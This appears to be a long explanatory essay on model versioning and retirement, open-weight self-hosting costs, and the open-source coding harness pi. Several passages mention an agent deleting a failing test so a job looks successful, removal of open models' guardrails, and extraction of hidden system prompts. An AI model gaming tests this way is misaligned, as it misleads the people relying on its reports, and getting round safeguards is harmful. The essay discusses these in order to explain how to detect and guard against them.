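A company might sell software that uses a hosted model to flag urgent findings in radiology reports. It could plan to adjust its prompts and test each new version of the software on a fixed set of 2,000 reports before release. This plan assumes that the company decides when its product changes. A pinned model ID gives it that control over the weights, but an update to the provider's sampling software would reach patients without the company testing it first.

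Retirement is harder to plan for. The FDA expects planned modifications to be specific enough to verify, so a plan to adopt whatever model Anthropic recommends next would probably be too vague. If the replacement falls outside the plan, the company may need a new clearance. The FDA's target for deciding on the most common type of application is 90 days of its own review time, and the company has to test the replacement before applying, so sixty days' notice is too short unless the company starts well before the announcement. OpenAI's six months' notice might be enough, if OpenAI gives it in full.

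### The case against keeping old versions

The main argument against keeping pinned versions available for a long time is that old models tie up hardware. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them so that it would have enough capacity for both old and new work.

A model occupies memory even if few people use it. If its weights fill eight chips, the provider needs all eight even for ten customers. With few customers, the provider also has fewer requests to process together in a batch, so each answer costs more to produce. Fifty old versions with a handful of users each could take up a lot of equipment that the provider would otherwise use for everyone else.

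A pinned model also keeps its faults. Because the provider promises not to change the weights, it can fix a weakness in them only by releasing another model. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 resists prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or file) better than Opus 4.6, so a company that stays on 4.6 for consistency remains more vulnerable. But a new version can be worse in other respects. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 was slightly more likely than 4.6 to give overly detailed advice about using controlled drugs.

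Safeguards also become outdated. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognize signs of distress more reliably, and someone still talking to an older model would not have benefited. Providers can partly solve this by putting a new classifier in front of old weights, which is a good reason for Anthropic to leave classifiers out of its promise. If a guarantee froze the whole service, the provider could not fix its flaws, including any newly discovered way around its protections.

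These are strong reasons not to keep every version forever, but they don't show that 60 days is the right period. They also don't justify redirecting requests to a newer model without warning, since returning an error would use no more hardware.

### Overlap, preserved weights and a version for the whole service

Customers can start testing a replacement when it comes out, so the overlap between the two models matters as much as the formal notice. Opus 4.5 customers got 60 days' notice in November 2026, but the recommended replacement, Opus 5.5, will have been available for about four months by the time their model retires. Gemini 3.7 Flash overlapped with its successor for 36 days. A provider could promise a minimum overlap, perhaps six months, without committing to keep any model for years.

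A provider could also charge for longer support. OpenAI says that in some cases developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. This is a fair answer to the hardware objection, because the people who want the old model pay for the chips. OpenAI publishes no price for this. The arrangement will not help a student trying to repeat an experiment.

Others want official long-term support. Arknill asked makers of AI coding tools for it, and a user in the OpenAI forum thread *How can OpenAI balance rapid innovation with API stability guarantees?* proposed it, with fixed timelines, for enterprise customers. The user also proposed "strict guarantees that existing prompts continue to function as expected". No provider could honestly guarantee that, because the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on another with the same version.

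A version number for the whole service would be more practical. Each response could carry a number for the weights and others for the serving software, the classifiers and any hidden instructions. If the auth.ts job began failing on Tuesday and only the classifier number had changed since Monday, the developer would know to investigate the classifier. The provider would not have to reveal what the classifier blocks. OpenAI introduced something similar in 2023, a `system_fingerprint` in API responses that identifies the configuration of its servers. But a large provider changes its servers constantly and runs different software on different chips. Customers would learn very little from a number that changed every hour, so somebody would have to decide which changes count, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that a provider can misjudge that.

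Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models, and hopes to make past models publicly available again one day. Its reasons include the possible welfare of the models. Before retiring Claude Sonnet 3.6, Anthropic interviewed it about its retirement. The answers were mostly neutral but included a request for more help for users who had grown attached to particular models, and Anthropic then published a support page for them.

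Preserving a retired model's weights allows Anthropic to bring the model back, which might matter in a lawsuit or a scientific dispute. To reproduce an old answer faithfully, Anthropic would also need the serving software of the time, but its commitment is to preserve the weights. Customers can't run the preserved copy while the model is retired. Some users would like providers to release the weights instead. One thread on OpenAI's forum is a request for the company to release the weights of its video model Sora 2 before shutting it down. People could then keep the model indefinitely, but OpenAI could no longer update its safeguards or withdraw it.

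## Running an open-weight model instead

People can already download and keep some very capable models. In November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked it first among open-weight models in early December. Anyone who downloads it and has the hardware can keep running it even if Moonshot closes its own service.

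### What the file fixes and what it leaves open

A downloaded model is a set of files, and a user can calculate a checksum for each of them. A checksum is a short string that depends on every bit of a file, so changing even one weight would almost certainly change the checksum. The user can recalculate the checksums a year later to check whether the files have changed, while customers who use a hosted model ID have to trust the provider's promise that the weights stay fixed.

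Open-weight files need an inference engine, a program that loads the weights and produces tokens, and the engine's settings can change the answers greatly. In *It's Time to Deploy*, Kummer describes a test by the consultancy Bollwerk Labs with Kimi K3, the July 2026 model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro. The test measured the share of known warning signs in company filings that K3 found. The same weights scored 0.42 with one server configuration, 0.61 with another and 0.64 through Moonshot's API.

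The test program requested answers in JSON, a structured data format. In the first configuration, the engine enforced that format from the first token, which had to be an opening brace, so the model could not reason before answering. It wrote about 180 tokens per request. The second configuration added a "reasoning parser", which let the model reason freely and applied the format only to the final answer, and the model wrote about 1,500 tokens per request. The second configuration also stored its cache at lower precision, so the effect of the parser alone is slightly uncertain. The engine gave no warning in the first case, which shows that people who run their own server can make a model perform worse without noticing.

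Another piece is the chat template, which turns a conversation into the token sequence the model takes as input, with markers for who is speaking. K3's template is a small program, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a popular inference engine. A matching parser separates the model's output into reasoning, answer text and tool calls. The developers occasionally saw K3 write a tool call in a form the parser did not handle, and the parser returned an empty list of calls. In the auth.ts job, the model would output a call to run the tests, but the tests would not run.

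The harness also has to work correctly with the model. A user who deployed K3 noted on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that each request must include the model's earlier reasoning. A harness that left it out would recreate much of the Claude Code fault of March 2026.

To reproduce last year's behaviour, a user therefore has to keep the engine and its libraries, the template and parsers, the precision of the weights and cache, and the sampling settings. The easiest way is to save the whole software environment as a container image, a single package that runs the same way on other machines with suitable hardware. At launch, vLLM supported K3 only through a container image because that support relied on several unfinished components. For the older Kimi K2.6, a copy of Moonshot AI's deployment guide recommends one manually verified version of vLLM and warns that nightly builds may be unstable.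 Even with all of this pinned, rounding can change some answers unless the engine also adds numbers in a fixed order.

Access to the weights allows better experiments on the model's behaviour, though it doesn't explain that behaviour by itself. If the model deletes a test, the person running it can rerun the request with one instruction removed, read the probability of every alternative token, or record the model's internal calculations. These experiments may show what triggers the behaviour. Tracing it to training would require the training data, which developers rarely release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

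### How much memory a model needs

The memory for the weights, in bytes, is

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (individual weights) and *b* is the number of bits for each. K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each they would take 5.6 terabytes, and at 4 bits 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

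Part of the difference comes from how quantization works. In Moonshot's 4-bit format, a weight can take only a few values, such as 2, 3, 4 or 6 times a scale that it shares with 31 others. If the scale is 1, a weight of 2.4 becomes 2 and a weight of 5.2 becomes 6. The scale takes another 8 bits, so each weight uses 4.25 bits on average, for a total of about 1.49 terabytes. Moonshot also stores some parts of the model at higher precision.

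Rounding this coarse can harm a model if the developer applies it after training. Moonshot simulated the rounding during the later stages of K3's training so that the model could adapt to it. The 4-bit weights are therefore the original release, not a compressed copy.

Small errors in the memory estimate can be expensive. Eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, which looks like enough for 1.4 terabytes but is 25 gigabytes too little for the actual files. Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves about 743 for working memory. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, K3 activates only 104 billion parameters for each token because it divides most of its weights among 896 "experts" and uses 16 at a time. This reduces computation but not memory, since the next token may need any of the other experts.

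Working memory mostly holds the processed text of current conversations. The user on Hugging Face ran K3 on sixteen H200s, an older type of GPU, and after loading the weights had room for 308,608 tokens, less than a third of one conversation at K3's maximum length. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, an article by the hosting company Umans, describes adding about three terabytes of ordinary memory so that coding sessions can resume after a pause without reprocessing everything.

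Stronger quantization lets the model fit on cheaper machines. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores the experts at 2.5 bits per weight, or about 875 gigabytes by the formula, and runs on eight H200s. But its weights differ from those Moonshot released, and K3 was not trained with rounding that coarse, so a firm should test it as if it were a different model.

### Monthly rent and the API price

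GPU rental prices vary widely. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, offered eight B300s for $53.92 an hour on 12 November at spot rates, which means a customer can lose the machine without notice. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the market price at $10.85 an hour per GPU on 28 November, or $86.80 for eight. Over a 730-hour month, eight GPUs would cost about $39,400 at Spheron's rate or $63,400 at the market price.

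Moonshot's own API charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The firm in the previous section's example runs 10,000 jobs a month, each with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. It would pay 30 cents per job through this API, or $3,000 a month. Renting a machine around the clock would cost 13 to 21 times as much.

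A customer with more jobs to run could use the machine more efficiently. Kummer increased the load on eight B300s until K3's throughput stopped rising, at about 21,500 new input tokens per second or 5,240 output tokens per second. At those speeds, one job would occupy the machine for about 6.6 seconds, 4.7 for reading and 1.9 for writing. A fully loaded machine could complete about 400,000 jobs a month.

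Caching makes it harder for a rented machine to beat the API on price. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that more than 95% of the input in their coding-agent data came from the cache. Moonshot charges $0.20 per million cached tokens, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If 95% of the input is cached, the API price per job falls from 30 cents to about 13 cents. Caching also speeds up the rented machine, raising its capacity to about 620,000 jobs by Kummer's figures, but the saving is smaller.

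| Break-even point | Rent of $53.92 an hour | Rent of $86.80 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | 131,000 jobs a month (33% of capacity) | 211,000 jobs a month (53%) |
| 95% of input cached | 305,000 jobs a month (49%) | 491,000 jobs a month (79%) |

These figures understate the cost of self-hosting, because they assume hundreds of simultaneous requests and ignore staff and spare machines. Spheron measured only 2,073 output tokens per second from K3.1 Pro with 64 simultaneous requests. At the higher rent, that comes to $11.63 per million output tokens, more than Moonshot charges.

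Much lower estimates exist, but they depend on the assumed GPU rent. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives $0.10 to $0.14 per million tokens of coding-agent traffic, counting input and output together, with GPUs at $2.26 to $3.00 an hour. At $10.85 an hour, the $0.10 estimate would rise to about $0.50. Moonshot's API would charge $0.37 per million tokens if 95% were cached input, 4% new input and 1% output.

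Self-hosting looks better for work that can wait. The firm could save up its 10,000 jobs and run them together on a fully loaded machine in about 18 hours, for roughly $1,600 at the higher rent. Bollwerk Labs cut the time needed to load the weights from 31 minutes to 11, so starting and stopping the machine adds little. But batching doesn't suit a programmer who needs auth.ts repaired right away.

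### A smaller model on a personal computer

Qwen3.8-27B is a popular open-weight model with about 27 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth of K3.1 Pro's. It received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, according to *Open source* on the news page AIAIAI.FYI. Its weights would take 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but take 13.5 at 4 bits. The 4-bit version and the few gigabytes of working memory it needs fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

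The model's speed is limited by how fast the card can read the weights from memory. If the card reads 1,000 gigabytes per second and has to read all 13.5 gigabytes of weights for every token, it can produce at most about 74 tokens per second for one user. Someone who already owns the computer pays little besides electricity. A computer that draws 400 watts for eight hours a day, 22 days a month, would use about $14 of electricity a month at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

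A model this small will probably fail more often on long or difficult jobs. It may still be good enough to summarize private documents or make a repair like the one to auth.ts, where the tests show whether the code works. Unlike the model Apple builds into its devices, it changes only when the user replaces it.

### How far open models trail

Raschka measured the gap by taking each open-weight model's score on a common index and finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

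Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly.

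Open-weight models have almost caught up with closed ones on one benchmark for coding agents. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. But K3.1 Pro scores only 31.5% on ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild entire programs, compared with 65.0% for a closed model, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). A company might therefore lose very little by switching if it uses the model to repair small faults, but a lot if it uses it to build whole programs.

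Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single figure for the gap hides such differences. These comparisons also cover only public models, and a closed laboratory may have reached the same scores earlier with an unreleased model.

### Renting an open model from a host

Most people who use a large open model don't need to rent a whole machine, because many companies run such models on shared hardware and charge by the token, as closed providers do. If one host raises its prices or withdraws the model, customers can switch to another host that runs the same model. But the host, like a closed provider, controls the serving stack.

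The differences between hosts can be large. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave a mathematics exam to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on several hosts. The model scored 93.3% on many of them but 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure. Azure was using an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so requests for high effort ran at medium. Microsoft then fixed the problem. Gao and colleagues' audit of hosted Llama models suggests that this was not an isolated case.

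Speed differs even more. CoreWeave (2026), itself a host, published figures from Artificial Analysis for Kimi K2.6 on eleven services in May. CoreWeave was fastest at 205 tokens per second, Moonshot's own service produced 48, and Parasail was slowest at 22. The chart labelled three services as using a lower-precision number format, and two of them were among the three slowest, so lower precision doesn't guarantee speed. The figures don't show whether any service gave worse answers.

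Moonshot has reason to care about this, because users may blame its model for a host's mistakes. Since 2025 it has published a program that sends the same requests to its own API and to other hosts, then compares how often the model calls a tool and whether the calls have a valid format. This is a sensible test for agents because a host could do well on an exam-style benchmark and still garble the request to run the tests in auth.ts.

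Customers can reduce the risk by choosing one host that states its precision and engine version, and by running their own tests there. If they buy through a gateway that distributes requests among hosts, they should also pin the host. Otherwise the serving stack will vary from one request to the next under the same model name.

### Privacy, continuity and upkeep

Privacy depends on who owns the machines that run the model. If a firm uses its own hardware, its documents can stay in the building. If it rents a machine, they go to one infrastructure company of its choice. A host that charges by the token also receives every prompt. For a hospital or a law firm, privacy may matter more than the cost per token or a few months' lag in capability.

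Self-hosting also protects customers when a provider withdraws a model. TrustList reports that Moonshot will retire its hosted K2 models by the end of December 2026. Customers who depend on K2.6 can download its weights or move to another host, which people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT could not do. A copy on their own machines would also keep working through an order like the one that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

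In exchange, the firm takes over work that a provider would otherwise do. The user who ran K3 on sixteen H200s first tried the vLLM engine, which loaded about 130 gigabytes onto each GPU instead of the expected 98. Doubling the number of GPUs barely reduced this, which suggested a fault in vLLM. Another engine, SGLang, worked, but only after the user fixed two problems with the network and file storage. If such work took half of an engineer's time and cost $8,000 a month, the firm would need about 27,000 more jobs a month (at 30 cents each) to break even.

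Security updates to the engine conflict with pinning here too, and the firm has to rerun its tests after each one. The standard command for starting K3 lets the engine run code from the model's download page, so someone should review that code and save a pinned copy.

A self-hosted model also comes without the provider's safety classifiers. This benefits a researcher whose harmless biology questions keep triggering a fallback. But a company that offers the model to the public has to supply its own filters and watch for misuse, and a small company may do this much less well than Anthropic or OpenAI.

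### The objection that nobody can recall released weights

Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 in one evening, and OpenAI needed about a day to replace the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Moonshot can't do either for K3.1 Pro, because it has no control over the copies people have downloaded. If someone discovered a serious danger in the model, Moonshot could publish a corrected one, but the people most likely to misuse the old one would have no reason to switch.

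Users can also remove an open model's guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. If a criminal runs the model privately, the developer has no account to close. Tests before release also can't show everything the model will be able to do, because better harnesses may get more out of the same weights, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

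One reply is that an open release adds little danger if closed models can already do the same things. UK AISI found open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor. During those months, software companies can use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses. This reply is fairly good for software if companies make the repairs, but it is weaker for biology, because nobody can patch the human body and a closed model's classifiers may have been blocking the dangerous uses.

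Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge before a release. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*, Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of some of K3.1 Pro's training for this reason, and the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. The model failed about twice as often but kept most of the ability, and someone with suitable data could train it further.

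Mozilla defends open models by pointing to people commercial providers are unlikely to serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal. These are strong arguments for small, specialized models, but neither project requires releasing a model as capable as K3.1 Pro. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

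The disagreement is hard to settle because users want open weights for the same reason critics fear them, which is that no company or government can take the model away from anyone who has a copy, whether a hospital or a criminal. The case for withholding weights therefore depends on how much harm the model could do. It is strongest for models near the frontier and weak for older or smaller ones whose abilities are already widely available.

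### Closed models for the hard jobs only

A firm doesn't have to choose one kind of model for everything. It could try each job on K3.1 Pro and send only the failures to a closed model. Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token, so the example job would cost 60 cents there instead of 30 (again ignoring caching). If a share *q* of the jobs fails on the first attempt, the average cost in dollars is

$$C = 0.30 + 0.60\,q$$

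This is cheaper than using Opus 5.5 for everything as long as fewer than half of the jobs fail. If one job in five failed, the firm would pay $4,200 for its 10,000 jobs instead of $6,000. Failed jobs would take longer, though, since the second model starts only after the first has finished.

The arrangement works only if the firm can recognize a failure. For auth.ts it can run the tests, but an agent that deletes a failing test would seem to have succeeded, so the firm should run its own copy of the original tests, stored where the agent can't change them. Failures are much harder to recognize in a report or a legal summary, where checking the answer may cost more than using the stronger model.

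A firm can avoid paying for the failed attempt by sorting jobs in advance. Mozilla's analysis suggests that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a skilled person less than about eight hours, and that closed models do better on longer ones. A firm could start by sending only the longer tasks to a closed model, then adjust the cutoff using its own results. It could also sort by privacy, using a local model for customer records and sending a closed one only questions that contain no personal data.

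The closed model can still change without notice, but fewer jobs depend on it. If the provider withdraws it, the firm can move the hard jobs to the open model and accept more failures until it finds a replacement. The firm should record which model handled each job. Otherwise, if a problem in the open model's serving stack sends more jobs to the closed model, the firm might notice only a larger bill.

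## Coding tools the user can read and change: the case of pi

Even a firm that runs its own copy of a model needs a harness, and an update to the harness can change how the model behaves. The programmer Mario Zechner started using Claude Code in April 2025 because it was simple and predictable. By November, he complained in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025) that Anthropic changed its system prompt and tools with every release, which broke his routines. He also objected that coding agents add text to the model's context without showing it to the user. In response, he built pi, an open-source harness with a very short prompt and few tools.

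### A record of Claude Code's prompts

Zechner already had evidence for his complaint. Claude Code's saved session files contained the conversation but left out the system prompt and the tool definitions. In August 2025 he published a tool that recovers them, and described how it works in *cchistory* (2025):

1. It downloads an old version of Claude Code from npm, a public library of software packages.
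2. It removes the check that stops outdated versions from running.
3. It sends the single word "hello" and records everything the program sends to Anthropic.
4. It saves the system prompt, the tool definitions and any text added to the user's message, so that anyone can compare two versions.

The comparison showed some of the text that users couldn't see. For instance, Claude Code attached context to the first message of a session, with a note to the model that the context "may or may not be relevant".

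One change between versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.67 concerned searching. In 1.0.0, Anthropic told the model to find files with a built-in tool called Grep, but to count matches by running a separate program, `rg`, from the command line. In 1.0.67, it told the model to use the built-in tool for every search and never to run `grep` or `rg` as a command.

This mattered on Zechner's computer, where he had redefined `grep` in a way that failed with the options Claude gave it. He reported that things "improved vastly" after the change, but he had also repaired his `grep` command, so the new instructions may explain only part of the improvement.

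Anthropic revised the prompt again in September 2025, when it released Claude Code 2.0 with Sonnet 4.5. According to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, the system prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169. Anthropic deleted an instruction to verify solutions with tests where possible, probably because it had trained Sonnet 4.5 to do this anyway. The auth.ts request mentions the tests, so the model would almost certainly still run them. On a vaguer request, an older model might skip them if it received the new prompt without having had the new training. (Anthropic's length limit of April 2026, written for Opus 4.7, reached older models in this way.)

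A later archive, Piebald AI's *Claude Code System Prompts*, contained 515 pieces of prompt text in June 2026 and a record of changes across 216 versions. Piebald AI extracts the text directly from the program, so the archive includes instructions that a "hello" message would never trigger, such as those for compacting a long conversation. It doesn't show which pieces Claude Code used in a particular session, and neither archive can show what Anthropic changes on its servers.

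### Four tools and a loop

Pi gives the model four tools by default:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `read` | Returns the contents of a file, up to 2,000 lines unless the model asks for more |
| `write` | Creates a file or overwrites an existing one |
| `edit` | Replaces a passage, which the model has to quote exactly |
| `bash` | Runs a command, with no time limit unless the model sets one |

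The system prompt is about a page long. It describes the model's role, lists the tools, gives a few guidelines (such as reading a file before editing it) and says where to find pi's documentation. The original version of pi added only the user's standing instructions, from files called AGENTS.md. Users can replace the whole prompt.

The prompt and tool definitions together take up less than 1,000 tokens. Zechner thought the 10,000-token prompts of larger harnesses were unnecessary because recent models had learned in training what a coding agent does.

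Pi runs the model's tool calls in a loop until the model replies without calling a tool. Pi sets no limit on the number of steps.

Zechner left several common features out of pi, including sub-agents, which are separate model sessions that handle part of a job. He complained that Claude Code users couldn't see what a sub-agent had read or done. Pi can start another copy of itself instead. Zechner admitted, however, that when he uses this for code reviews, he sees the copy's full output but not all of its workings.

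### The auth.ts job in pi

| Stage | What happens | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pi combines its prompt, the tool definitions, AGENTS.md and the six-word request | All of this text, in pi's source code and the user's own files |
| First pass | The model runs the tests with `bash`, and three fail | The exact command and its output |
| Second pass | The model reads auth.ts and its test file | Which files it read, and whether it missed anything after line 2,000 |
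| Third pass | The model edits the code and reruns the tests | The old and new text, including any test it deleted |
| Fourth pass | The model reports success without calling a tool, so the loop ends | Whether the report matches the test results |

Claude Code's saved files also record commands and edits, so pi's advantage is greatest in the first row. If the model starts behaving differently, a developer using pi can check whether the prompt changed without reverse-engineering the program.

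Pi stores each session as a tree. If the model deleted a test on the third pass, the developer could go back to an earlier message, add "do not delete tests" and continue on a new branch. Running several branches with the new instruction and several without it would help show whether the deletion happened by chance or because of the prompt.

The developer can also keep the prompt and tools the same and change the model. Pi works with self-hosted models and with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other providers, and can switch between them during a session. The switch is imperfect. When a session moves from Claude to another company's model, for example, pi has to convert any reasoning Claude returned into ordinary text. Zechner had earlier connected other models to Claude Code, and they did badly. He blamed both Anthropic's tuning of Claude Code for Claude and the other models' weaker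 use of tools.

Pi runs every command without asking for permission. Zechner calls the safety checks in other agents mostly "security theater", because an agent that can read private files, run code and reach the internet has many ways to leak data. He advises worried users to run pi in a container, which limits what it can reach. As he argues, permission prompts won't stop a determined attacker, but they might still stop an ordinary mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder, which the user can't undo by reading the log afterwards.

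### Do short prompts make worse agents?

Zechner tested pi with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, running five trials of each task in the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0. Pi reached sixth place on the leaderboard, according to a summary of his talk *Building pi in a World of Slop* (2026). That was impressive for such a small program, but the competing harnesses ran with their own companies' preferred models, so the ranking compared models as well as harnesses.

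A comparison from May 2026 avoids this problem by running three harnesses with the same four open-weight models. The team behind one of them, Cline, ran the test, and *Pi: A Better AI Coding Tool, Locked Out* reproduces the scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Harness | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.1 | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 45.5% | 52.9% | 51.7% | 46.0% |
| Cline | 55.1% | 53.9% | 49.4% | 42.9% |
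| OpenCode | 37.1% | 51.7% | 52.8% | 39.3% |

The article concludes that there is no gap between the harnesses, which overstates how well pi did. On average pi scored 49.0%, close to Cline's 50.3% and above OpenCode's 45.2%, but with Kimi K2.6 it was almost ten points behind Cline. The one-point difference with DeepSeek V4 Pro means very little, since confirming it would take about 39,000 runs with each harness.

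Pi did better in a test that the data company Databricks ran on tasks from its own codebase of several million lines. Earendil's *Pi, Minimal and Performant* (2026) reports that pi with Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate of any combination of tool and model tested, and cost much less per task than Claude Code or Codex. Earendil has owned pi since May 2026, so it had good reason to publicize this result, but it also quotes Databricks' own conclusion that simple harnesses often did best on Databricks' work.

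These results suggest that a short prompt is enough for many coding tasks. They are weaker evidence that it can serve the other purposes of a long prompt. In Claude Code 2.0, for example, Anthropic added a rule against overwriting a project's main branch by force, and a benchmark that only checks whether the code works would not give the model a higher score for following it.

### Why vendors keep rewriting their prompts

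Anthropic has since moved some way towards Zechner's view. In July 2026, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team discussed the tool's prompt with Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The team had cut the prompt by about 80% for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but older models still got the full version.

Their reason was that each model needs different instructions. Early models did better with many examples, but newer ones were more creative without them. Strict prohibitions could also conflict with what the user asked for and confuse the model. Wu described an instruction to always verify changes to a program's user interface. This made sense for a redesign but was wasteful when a user only wanted to reword a button, so the team softened it.

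This is a good reason to change prompts often, and also a problem for pi. A single short prompt may suit some models better than others, and pi's weak score with Kimi K2.6 might be an example, though it could also have come from the tools or from chance. Anthropic can test a new prompt on far more tasks than most users can, though Wu said the team still doesn't have complete confidence in each change. The company could still list the changes in its changelog.

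### Other degrees of openness

Several larger companies let users read at least part of what the companies send to the model. Most of the examples in this table come from Willison's collection *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*.

| Product | Source code | Prompts | Can users change them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat apps | Closed | Anthropic publishes them, with an archive back to July 2024 | No |
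| Claude Code | Closed | Outsiders extract them from the program | Yes, by patching the program |
| OpenAI's Codex | Open | In the public code, except for what OpenAI's server adds | Yes, except for the server's part |
| Mistral's Vibe | Open | In separate text files | Yes |
| Pi | Open | In the public code | Yes, or replace them entirely |

Reading Codex's prompts can help users understand some odd behaviour. In them, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. A developer writing a fantasy game might find this useful to know.

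A prompt that a company publishes separately from its product is useful only if the company keeps it accurate. After xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed several lines in its prompt. Willison found that one of them had never appeared in the prompts xAI published on GitHub. Such a mismatch is less likely with an open-source harness, because users can run the same code they read.

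An open-source harness can still alter the model's context in unwanted ways. Zechner criticized OpenCode, which is also open source, for removing tool results that the model might still need. He also objected to harnesses that send the model an error report after every edit, because half-finished code is bound to contain errors. A user who disagrees with such a choice in an open-source tool can at least find it and change it.

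### What pi cannot show

Pi's log records what pi sent, but a provider can add more text before the request reaches the model. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, without giving it any other information, and it answered correctly, so OpenAI had evidently supplied the date. Another user then got GPT-5 to output what appeared to be a hidden prompt, which Willison couldn't confirm but thought was probably accurate. It set the default level of detail to 3 out of 10 and included the line "Juice: 64". "Juice" is also the name of the reasoning budget that OpenAI reportedly lowered in Codex in July 2026. If OpenAI changed a number like this in a hidden prompt, pi's log wouldn't show it.

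Pi can't show the model's full reasoning either. It receives only what the provider chooses to return, along with encrypted data that it has to send back in later requests. But a user could check whether pi had sent that data. A fault like the one in March 2026, when Claude Code kept discarding earlier reasoning, would be much easier to find in a harness whose requests and source code users can inspect.

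### Upkeep

Someone has to keep an open harness working as providers change their services. Providers use different names for the same setting and return reasoning in different places, so pi needs a large set of tests. Zechner warned that even these tests don't guarantee that a new model will work.

His attention is limited too. After the popular agent OpenClaw adopted pi as its core, automated accounts flooded the project with poor bug reports and code. He began automatically closing every newcomer's first contribution and asking for a short explanation in the person's own words. Few of the automated accounts came back.

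Pi also changes. In 2025 Zechner wrote that it "does not and will not support MCP", a standard way of connecting outside tools to a model. One popular MCP package for controlling a web browser added 13,700 tokens of tool descriptions to every session, more than thirteen times the size of pi's own prompt and tools. But Earendil's *Pi 1.0*, published on 1 October 2026, announced built-in MCP support and a way to load tools only when the model needs them. The company explained that it waits to add a feature until it has proved useful. Bader's reference article *Pi* reports that the default prompt and tools were still under 1,000 tokens in November.

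By 27 November pi had reached version 1.7.0, according to Releasebot's *Earendil Works Release Notes*. A user who left Claude Code to avoid frequent updates would therefore have to pin pi as well, or read the changes in each release. Few people will read them, but anyone who does can warn the others.

By default, pi also reports each installation and update to its own website, with the version and some system details. Brethof AI's *Pi Coding Agent review* notes that one setting turns this off.

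### Using a Claude subscription in another company's tool

The price of using Claude through pi depends on Anthropic's subscription rules, which changed repeatedly in 2026. At first, subscribers could sign in to pi with their Claude account and use their plan's allowance. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Cherny announced on X late on Friday 3 April that plans would no longer cover outside agents. The rule took effect the next day, though subscribers could still use Claude in those tools if they paid separately.

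VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* explains Anthropic's technical reason for the rule. Anthropic's own tools are designed to reuse cached text as much as possible, which makes each request cheaper to serve. Some outside agents also run around the clock, while Anthropic sets its limits for ordinary individual use. These are fair reasons to charge heavy users more, but they apply less well to someone who runs pi by hand for a few hours a day. The rule also protects Claude Code from competition.

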